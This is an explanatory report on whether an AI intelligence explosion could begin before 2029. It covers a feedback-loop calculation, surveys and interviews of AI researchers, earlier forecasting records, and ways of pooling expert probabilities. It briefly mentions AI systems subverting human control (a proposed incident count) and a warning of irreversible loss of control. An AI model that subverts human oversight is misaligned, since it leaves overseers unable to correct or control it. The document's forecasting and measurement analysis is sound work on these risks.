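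METR also saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. If that is right, several of the limits that might stop the loop will not take effect before late 2027. METR has little confidence in its finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

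Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period that METR studied, so a doubled pace does not show that progress would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of this in September. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency > 1

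They set the returns to research, r, to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5 ECI points per e-fold gain in effective compute. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model raised the productivity of Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

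To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no measurable uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over those 16 points, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Even with the 4x figure, which they consider very likely too high, the gain is below the 15% threshold. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

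The conclusion depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collected, and effort still triples, r is about 2.1. The table applies their formula to several values of r discussed earlier, but the calculations are not theirs.

| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% | about 470x |
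| 1 | 15% | 12x |
| 1.7 | 9.0% | 4.3x |
| 2.1 | 7.3% | 3.2x |

A 4x uplift amounts to 8.7% per point, so it passes at r = 2.1 and narrowly fails at r = 1.7. A 2x uplift, at the top of METR's survey, amounts to 4.3% per point and fails in every row. The 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October would seem to just pass at r = 1, but they were using a newer model than Opus 4.8. At r = 1, each additional ECI point raises the required uplift by about a sixth.

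Both the pass and the fail are uncertain, because the inputs have errors in both directions. The 4x figure covers only people's own work, but research effort also includes experiments. If staff work has a one-third weight in research effort, a 4x uplift raises effort by only 1.6x, or 2.9% per point, which fails even at r = 2.1. However, averaging over 16 points hides any recent acceleration. If uplift rose from 2x to 4x over the last four points alone, the latest gain would be 17% per point, which passes even at r = 1. Making both corrections gives about 6% per point, which fails at both values of r.

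The higher value of r may be an overestimate. If companies are using vastly more computing power to run research agents, their research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. Efficiency and effort could both be growing tenfold, which would make r 1 again. The 6.5 is also uncertain, because it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra training compute does, even on a fixed stock of chips.

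In a note about the paper, its co-authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues cite the paper and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They may be right, but the formula gives the director little reason to think the loop is already self-sustaining, and no firm reason to think it isn't.

### What laboratories could publish

The companies already hold most of the missing numbers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a list of figures that they think companies could measure and share. The most useful ones match the uncertain inputs in their formula:

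| What a laboratory could publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of its models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and so the value of r |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing, and how much a gain in staff productivity adds to it |
| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms still help on a fixed stock of chips |
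| A randomised trial of the productivity gained from a more capable model | The gain in research effort per ECI point |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How close AI is to doing all of the research |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would also show how the work is changing. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than wages. This share should rise as AI replaces staff. Another is how researchers divide their time. Once AI agents write the code, researchers might spend all day waiting for experiments, which would mean computing power is the bottleneck, or checking the agents' work, which would mean human review is. The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, since faster research is more dangerous if people can no longer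 oversee it.

Epoch AI suggests a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. Companies could then report uplift separately for tasks such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next. Separate figures would be much more informative than a single average of 4x or 12x, because whichever task improves least may limit the loop.

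A trial would probably help most with the director's question. Suppose a company gave randomly chosen teams a model that scored five ECI points higher than the other teams' model, and gave all the teams the same computing power for experiments. For the loop to sustain itself, the teams with the better model would have to get about 2.2 times as much research done if r is 1, or 1.4 times as much if r is 2.1. A gain of 10% would fall well short of both. The company could publish the result without revealing which methods the teams had discovered, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would apply much less.

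## What experts believe, and why they disagree

Until AI companies publish better data on the loop, the director has to rely partly on other people's judgement. Most of the AI researchers surveyed or interviewed on the subject think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen. None of them has been asked the director's question, which is about an explosion that begins before the end of 2029.

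### Surveys and interviews

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which has run four since 2016, all of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 edition. Each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Most participants who received this question thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

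The director can't use that answer as a forecast, because it assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. Someone who expects AI to reach that point in 2090 could rate the argument very likely to be correct and still see almost no chance of an explosion by 2029.

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released its coding agent. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

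When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Changing the wording moved the answer about three times as far as eight years of AI progress did. Even the earlier date is a poor guide to 2029, since a median of 2042 is compatible with either a tiny or a substantial chance of arrival by then.

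In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question much closer to the director's. They recruited eight experts with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute would grow, during some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

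This means tripling the pace on a logarithmic scale, so that a year's progress takes four months. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year for two years. METR's test is easier to meet than the director's in that a threefold pace is enough and faster chip purchases would count, but its deadline makes it harder. An explosion that began in late 2028 would meet her definition but would probably have too little time to meet METR's.

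For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 interviews, researchers doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because computing power might run short. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a process that speeds up with each generation and eventually continues without people, but they did not specify a pace.

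In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how far AI would automate their work within five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, two expected only modest help, and four were somewhere in between. All eight thought engineering tasks such as coding and debugging would account for most of the automation.

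The most recent poll is also one of the weakest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers in October 2026. About 26% thought AI could already help create better versions of itself and continue the process with little human involvement. Another 21% expected this within two years. The sample is small, and some respondents may have counted ordinary coding assistance as AI helping to improve itself.

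| Study | Respondents and date | Question | Answer | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8 researchers, 2024 | How much of your work will AI automate in five years? | From modest help to half or more | AI contributes to AI research |
| AI Impacts, latest edition | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply? | Even odds by 2042 | AI can do all of AI research (and every other task) |
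| Cybernews poll | 103 researchers, October 2026 | When will AI improve itself with little human involvement? | 26% already, 21% within two years | AI can do nearly all of AI research |
| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers, August–September 2025 | Open questions about automated research and an explosion | Two dismissed self-improvement; doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews | AI can do all of AI research; progress keeps accelerating |
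| METR pilot, pace | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, August 2025 | Will the growth of effective compute triple for two years before 2029? | Medians of 20% and 8% | Progress accelerates, though it need not sustain itself |
| Grace and colleagues | Part of a sample of 2,778 researchers, 2023 | If AI does nearly all research, could technology advance ten times faster within five years? | A majority said at least about even | Progress keeps accelerating; the wider world changes |
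| METR pilot, society | The same 18 people | How likely are four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year? | Medians above 18% for experts and below 0.5% for superforecasters | The wider world changes |

### Four positions and the best reason for each

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project think an explosion is likely soon. *Quickly, There's No Time*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account of their November 2026 update, reports that all the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" (a system that can do every part of AI research) in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

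Their strongest evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025 in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

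Paul Christiano, who defended gradual takeoff in 2018, now also expects very rapid progress soon. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His claim concerns danger as well as speed, so it isn't equivalent to a probability of an explosion.

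Chan and colleagues take the more cautious position that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it urgently. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They give no probability. Their best argument is that governments cannot wait until they are sure, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build. This argument could justify preparing whether the probability is 5% or 50%, so their urgency does not necessarily mean they think an explosion is likely.

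News reports can blur this distinction. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) writes near the top that, according to the authors, self-improving models "will create" an explosion. Olson mentions only later that the authors consider this far from certain.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that AI progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations with computing power and human labour held fixed. That figure isn't tied to a date and would include slow acceleration, so the probability of the director's event could be much lower.

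Others expect AI to speed up research considerably without an explosion. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, has sketched how this could happen if people keep doing the work that AI cannot, or keep finding new work to do. Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts would lead to a similar result. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write AI 2027's timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. The best reason for this position is that an AI that can solve well-defined tasks may still be unable to do a whole job reliably. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), adds that "enormous inertia" in the real world will delay social change.

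The most sceptical researchers think current methods can't lead to an explosion. Field and colleagues cite François Chollet, an AI researcher who argues that diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints would prevent one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction", according to HotNews.ro. One of the PhD students Field and colleagues interviewed argued that a few research ideas matter far more than the rest and that even experts struggle to recognise them in advance, while AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

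In the Cybernews poll, 52% of respondents agreed with the sceptics that AI able to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were enough. But someone could make that breakthrough, perhaps with AI's help, so a need for new methods is a better reason to doubt an explosion by 2029 than to rule one out for good.

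### Why new evidence rarely settles the argument

In July 2025, CSET brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds. CSET's report describes four of these ideas.

In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and the productivity gain from using it rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. Faster progress soon removes each bottleneck. In the "fizzle" picture, AI also takes over a growing share of the work, but the extra research yields too little to sustain further gains, and capability levels off early. In the picture CSET names after Amdahl's law, AI never learns to do certain tasks, so people still set the overall pace. In the "expanding pie" picture, each advance creates a need for new kinds of work that only people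 can do.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is consistent with all four views. Even if people always had to do a third of the work, research could still speed up as much as threefold. Someone who expects an explosion can see the doubling as an early point on a rising curve, while someone who expects Amdahl's law to limit the speedup can attribute it to automating the easiest tasks first, so neither has to change their mind about 2029.

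Apparent failures are just as ambiguous. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Participants who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and predict that better tools would fix the problem. CSET concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

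Better evidence would come from the kinds of work on which the pictures differ. CSET ranks research tasks by difficulty, from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, generating ideas, and setting a research strategy. AI success at the hardest tasks would count against the Amdahl picture, but it may come only shortly before full automation, leaving the director little time to use that evidence.

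Participants in METR's pilot agreed in advance that one result would be informative. If AI systems outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold pace would rise from 8% to 18%. This would close most of their gap with the experts, whose median would barely move, from 20% to 20.5%. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies had not clearly reached this level by July 2026.

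By contrast, neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027. The groups also disagreed about what would follow full automation. If a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought it more likely than not that the pace of progress would triple, but some superforecasters were far more doubtful. The director's 20% chance of an explosion after full automation looks low compared with the experts' answer, but she was forecasting a more extreme event than a tripling of the pace.

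Even if forecasters agreed about the pace of AI research, they would still disagree widely about its effects on the rest of the world. When METR asked experts and superforecasters to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates for extreme events in society, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally assumed that such a pace meant AI could do most human work, while the superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers and expected people to intervene. Participants at CSET's workshop had the same disagreement, partly because they differed on how quickly AI could learn unfamiliar work from few examples and how much trial and error other fields require.

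### Access, selection and incentives

People inside AI companies know things that outsiders can only estimate. In Tadepalli's model, uncertainty about how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Companies can measure that rate directly for their own models. Outsiders may also fall further behind, since half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to hold back models that can do AI research and use them internally.

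But insiders have an advantage only on such questions. Someone who has seen training records is a good source on algorithmic efficiency but may know less than the director about how quickly her funders will change their plans.

Field and colleagues found that most researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Some interviewees thought experience explained the difference. One former company researcher had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies in the first place. Suppose 30% of young researchers expect an intelligence explosion, and they are three times as likely as the rest to take a job at a leading company. Then 56% of the company's recruits will expect an explosion before seeing any internal results.

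Selection also affects the studies themselves. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept. AI Impacts finds respondents through their published papers, and leading companies now publish less, so it probably reaches too few researchers at those companies.

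Companies have a financial reason to sound confident. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies may need to raise another $20 billion every year, and so must manage investors' expectations. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. He may well be right, but he was speaking to investors, who have reason to welcome that forecast.

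Academics have incentives too, in their case to sound sceptical or stay quiet. One interviewee said that colleagues who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned the fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. Decades of unfulfilled promises about AI are a good reason for caution, but a researcher's silence is not evidence against an explosion if it is meant to protect a grant.

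Former company researchers may be especially useful sources because they have seen the work from inside and no longer depend on the company for a salary, though some may still own shares. Field and colleagues interviewed four, who had mixed views on whether the path was clear. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that inside experience does not lead everyone to the same conclusion.

METR's researchers have had unusual access to Anthropic's data without working for the company. Their access still depends on Anthropic's consent, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to choose a job at METR. Independent forecasters can also have financial ties. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that one member of the AI 2027 team worked for a venture capital firm that had invested early in Anthropic. These are reasons to ask for the data behind a forecast, though they don't make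 the forecast wrong.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo has one of the best-known forecasting records. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he described year by year how he expected AI to develop until 2026. Astral Codex Ten judges that most of the predictions that could be checked by April 2025 were right, but lists several errors. In 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he had expected, and AI matched good human players at the strategy game Diplomacy, which he had predicted for 2025. A predicted rise in AI-written propaganda had not happened. The blog's author helped write AI 2027, so this is a friendly assessment, but the errors it lists run in both directions.

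AI 2027 is harder to score, because its title suggests a firmer prediction than its authors made. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and several co-authors expected it later. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

At first, events seemed to move more slowly than the scenario. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. METR's October 2026 assessment, however, points to faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that has since appeared. This suggests that the revised model underestimated the pace of progress, though one such miss does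 not discredit a forecaster, since about one in 25 events with a 4% probability should happen.

Owen's interviewees also seem to have been too cautious on the whole. Only two of the eight expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Two years later, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects. One of Owen's interviewees called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. In METR's 2026 survey, the median self-reported gain in value was already 40% to 100%.

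The AI Impacts surveys show a similar tendency. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2042, but the median date has moved earlier in every new edition. If researchers had taken all the available evidence into account, the revisions should have gone in both directions. The respondents differed each time, so part of the change could come from who took part.

Forecasts of very powerful AI have often been too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but none was built. More recently, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. It also criticizes Anthropic for not predicting intermediate steps, which would have let outsiders start checking the forecast well before the deadline.

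In recent years, people have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would learn well-defined technical tasks, while some of the boldest forecasts of general capability have failed to come true on time. An intelligence explosion requires both technical skill and a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed at full strength, so neither record applies directly to the director's question.

Superforecasters have the most carefully scored records, but they earned them mainly on questions about world events over months, with many past cases to learn from. The outcome of METR's pilot won't reveal much about who is better at forecasting AI either. If no threefold acceleration occurs before 2029, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1 (0.92/0.80). If one does occur, the result will favour the experts by 2.5 to 1. It would take about 17 independent questions like this one, all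 with the answer "no", to favour the superforecasters by 10 to 1.

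## How far to move after consulting experts

None of the forecasters surveyed so far answered the director's exact question, so she decides to consult some experts herself. How she should use their answers depends partly on whether she hears their reasons or only their numbers.

### A reason and a number

Suppose a former engineer at an AI company tells the director that AI agents there now decide which experiments to run, which she didn't know. She thinks this is three times as likely if an explosion will begin by the end of 2029 as it is otherwise, so she triples her odds. If her probability was 5%, her odds go from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, which is a probability of about 14%.

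The engineer then mentions that his own probability is 14%. He also started at 5%, and he moved to 14% because of the agents. The director has already used that news. If she treated his probability as a second piece of evidence and tripled her odds again, she would get 9 to 19, or 32%, and would be counting the same news twice.

If he had said 30%, the agents would explain only part of his view. His odds would be 3 to 7, which is 2.7 times as high as 3 to 19, so something else must explain the difference. He may have other evidence, he may have started from a higher figure, or he may tend to exaggerate. If he can name another reason and she can judge it, she should use that reason and ignore his number. If a confidentiality agreement prevents him from explaining, his number is the only sign of what he knows, so it deserves some weight.

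Public evidence causes the same problem more often. The director has already read about METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. An expert whose forecast is based mainly on that estimate adds little beyond a second opinion on how to interpret it.

It also helps to ask how much evidence supports an estimate. A CSET policy brief recommends asking anyone who gives a probability of an AI risk how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. One expert may say 20% after weighing strong evidence on both sides, while another says 20% because they see no relevant evidence. The second estimate should move the director less.

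### Five answers and three averages

Suppose five experts give the director numbers without reasons. She asks them for the probability that the pace of AI progress triples by the end of 2029, because a tripling is easier to check than her own definition of an explosion. She also has to specify the starting point. If Anthropic has already doubled its pace since October 2025, it needs a further increase of only 50% to triple the old pace, but 200% to triple the present one. She chooses the whole field's pace in 2026. The experts answer 2%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

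The simplest way to pool these answers is the mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This gives 26%. The median, the middle answer when she lists them in order, is 20%. To average the log-odds, she converts each probability, takes the mean and converts back:

L = [ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))] / n

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.44, −1.39, −0.41 and 0.41. Their average is −1.54, which converts back to about 18%.

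The mean is the right choice if one of the experts has the correct picture of AI progress and the director doesn't know which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so her overall probability is the mean. The median is less sensitive to a single extreme answer. If the most confident expert had said 95% instead of 60%, the mean would have risen to 33% and the median would have stayed at 20%.

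The log-odds average is much more sensitive than the mean to differences between small probabilities. If the lowest answer had been 0.02% instead of 2%, the mean would have barely changed, but the log-odds average would have dropped from 18% to 8%. That drop is reasonable if the expert has good grounds for being so sure, but it gives him far too much influence if he is merely overconfident. A single answer of 0% would bring the log-odds average to zero.

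### Pushing the average outwards

All three averages can be too close to the experts' starting estimates. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that favours an event by 3 to 1. Each expert now says 75%, so any average of their answers is also 75%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios to get 9 to 1, or 90%.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible forecast, because no set of information about the event would justify it. Roughly speaking, someone with more information should make bolder forecasts, but averaging makes them more cautious.

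The usual remedy is extremizing, which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

L′ = a · L

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derived a formula of this kind with one adjustable parameter and tested it on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The formula beat several common ways of pooling. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why such a correction helps. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, random errors near either end tend to pull the mean towards 50%. This affects the median and the log-odds average much less. But each forecaster also gives a more cautious probability to allow for information they lack, even when others in the group have it, which makes all three averages too cautious.

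The correction is risky for the director. The blog post *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives a similar formula and notes that a factor of about 1.73 is close to a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. Multiplying her experts' average log-odds of −1.54 by 1.73 gives −2.67, or about 6%. She would then have almost no reason to move from her 5%, even though her five experts' typical answer is well above it.

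That happens because the formula pushes every forecast away from 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for instead pushing the average away from the base rate, the probability someone would give before seeing any specific evidence. If the director takes her own 5% as the base rate, the experts' average is 1.40 above it on the log-odds scale, and multiplying that distance by 1.73 gives a pooled probability of 37%. The same factor gives 6% when the starting point is 50%, and nobody can establish the right starting point for an event without precedent.

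The factor is just as hard to defend. According to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Neyman's result did well on data from the forecasting site Metaculus, though it is not clear that the theory applies there. Researchers can check a factor against hundreds of questions about elections and wars, but they have no past intelligence explosions to check it against. The director would do better to use the unadjusted average, especially if her experts have mostly read the same reports.

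### Experts who share a source

Suppose the director learns that the experts who said 20%, 40% and 60% all used the same mathematical model of takeoff, with slightly different inputs. If the model is wrong, all three estimates are wrong. She can pool those three first, which gives 39%, and then count the result as one estimate alongside the 2% and 8%. The overall pooled estimate then falls from 18% to about 9%.

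The result depends heavily on which three experts share the model. If they were the ones who said 2%, 8% and 20%, the same procedure would raise the pooled estimate to 30%. If they were the middle three, the pooled estimate would hardly change, at 16%. Treating the three as a single expert is a rough correction, because each may have used some independent judgment in choosing the inputs, but it is much better than ignoring the overlap.

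Usually experts overlap only partly. If the errors of every pair of experts have the same correlation ρ (rho), averaging n of them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent experts. Even a hundred would be worth fewer than two.

A mid-2026 forecast update by the AI Futures Project shows how careful people's forecasts can draw on the same judgements. To estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, Daniel Kokotajlo drew partly on a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. To estimate how fast that speed-up was growing, he partly deferred to Greenblatt and to his colleague Eli Lifland. Someone who averaged forecasts by all three would count some of Greenblatt's judgement more than once. The update discloses these sources, but most experts never say whose numbers went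 into theirs, so the director has to ask.

### From 5% to 10%

The director still has to decide how far to move from her own figure towards the pool. If w is the weight she gives the experts, her new log-odds are:

L_new = (1 − w) · L_own + w · L_pool

Her 5% has log-odds of −2.94. With w = 0.5, she moves halfway to the experts' log-odds, reaching −2.24, or 9.6%. In odds, she starts at 19 to 1 against, the experts are at 4.7 to 1, and she ends at 9.4 to 1.

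If she gives her own view a weight of one-half, she is treating the whole panel as a single adviser whose judgement is as good as hers. If she regarded each expert as her equal and all six opinions as independent, she would give her own view a weight of one-sixth. The table shows how her answer depends on these choices.

| How she treats the five answers | Experts' pooled figure | Her new figure |
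|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average, halfway | 18% | 10% |
| Median, halfway | 20% | 10% |
| Mean, halfway | 26% | 12% |
| Log-odds average extremized away from 50%, halfway | 6% | 6% |
| Highest three answers share a model, halfway | 9% | 7% |
| Lowest three answers share a model, halfway | 30% | 13% |
| Log-odds average, with herself as one of six equals | 18% | 14% |

A more serious difficulty is that the experts estimated the chance that the pace of progress would triple, not the chance of an explosion. The pace could triple and then stall, as in one of Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts, without compressing years of progress into months. If the director accepted 18% for a tripling, a 10% probability of an explosion would mean that about 55% of triplings turn into explosions. If she thought only a quarter would, the experts' answers would imply a probability of about 4%, and she would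 have no reason to raise her own estimate of 5%.

The cautious weight of one-half partly allows for this, but she still needs to judge what would follow a tripling. She believes that if AI alone could triple the pace, the acceleration would more likely than not continue. On that assumption, 10% is a defensible working figure. Experts could most usefully challenge that assumption, so she should ask each of the five what they expect to happen after a tripling. Their answers would also help her decide whether to raise her 25% chance that AI can do all of AI research in time, or her 20% chance that an explosion follows.

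### What people do with advice

Most people would probably move less than halfway. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran three studies of how much weight people gave to advice when revising their own estimates. Participants gave too much weight to their own opinions, which the researchers called egocentric discounting. They also formed views of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If the director moved only 30% of the way towards her experts, she would end up at 7%.

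According to *Seeking advice*, a later paper on how people gather opinions, this underweighting is the most consistent finding in the field. Averaging is usually the most accurate strategy, but experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, among others, found that people only sometimes combine their estimates with advice. Otherwise, they might keep their first answer or switch to the adviser's. A group that moves 30% of the way on average may therefore contain many people who didn't move at all.

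One explanation for discounting advice is that people know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. That would make some discounting sensible, but an experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* casts doubt on this explanation. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though both groups had received the same feedback about past accuracy. Neither unequal access to reasons nor a belief in one's own superior ability adequately explained the difference. The director could therefore write the six figures on unsigned cards and ask a colleague to combine them, which would give about 14% if the colleague averaged the log-odds.

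According to Yaniv (2012), people also give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. The director's rule of moving halfway has the same flaw if she applies it whatever the size of her panel. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. If each of those deserves as much weight as she does, the panel should get a weight of 1.7/2.7, or about 63%. That would take her to 11%, so the flaw matters little here. It would matter more if the experts had worked independently.

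The experiments don't settle the right weight for a question like hers, though. A typical task was to estimate the number of calories in an orange, which researchers can look up to see which strategy was most accurate. Averaging works less well when one adviser is much better than the rest and people can tell who. Nobody has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions, so the director can't identify such an adviser, and a fairly even weighting seems safer than choosing a favourite.

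### When forecasters argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what happens when people with opposing views on AI exchange arguments at length. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts on particular risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

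Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Karger and colleagues find the lack of persuasion puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong.

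Some readers objected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments about AI. The institute therefore ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

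The project lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. On the log-odds scale, the sceptics moved about 3% of the way towards the other group's starting point, and the concerned group moved about 5%.

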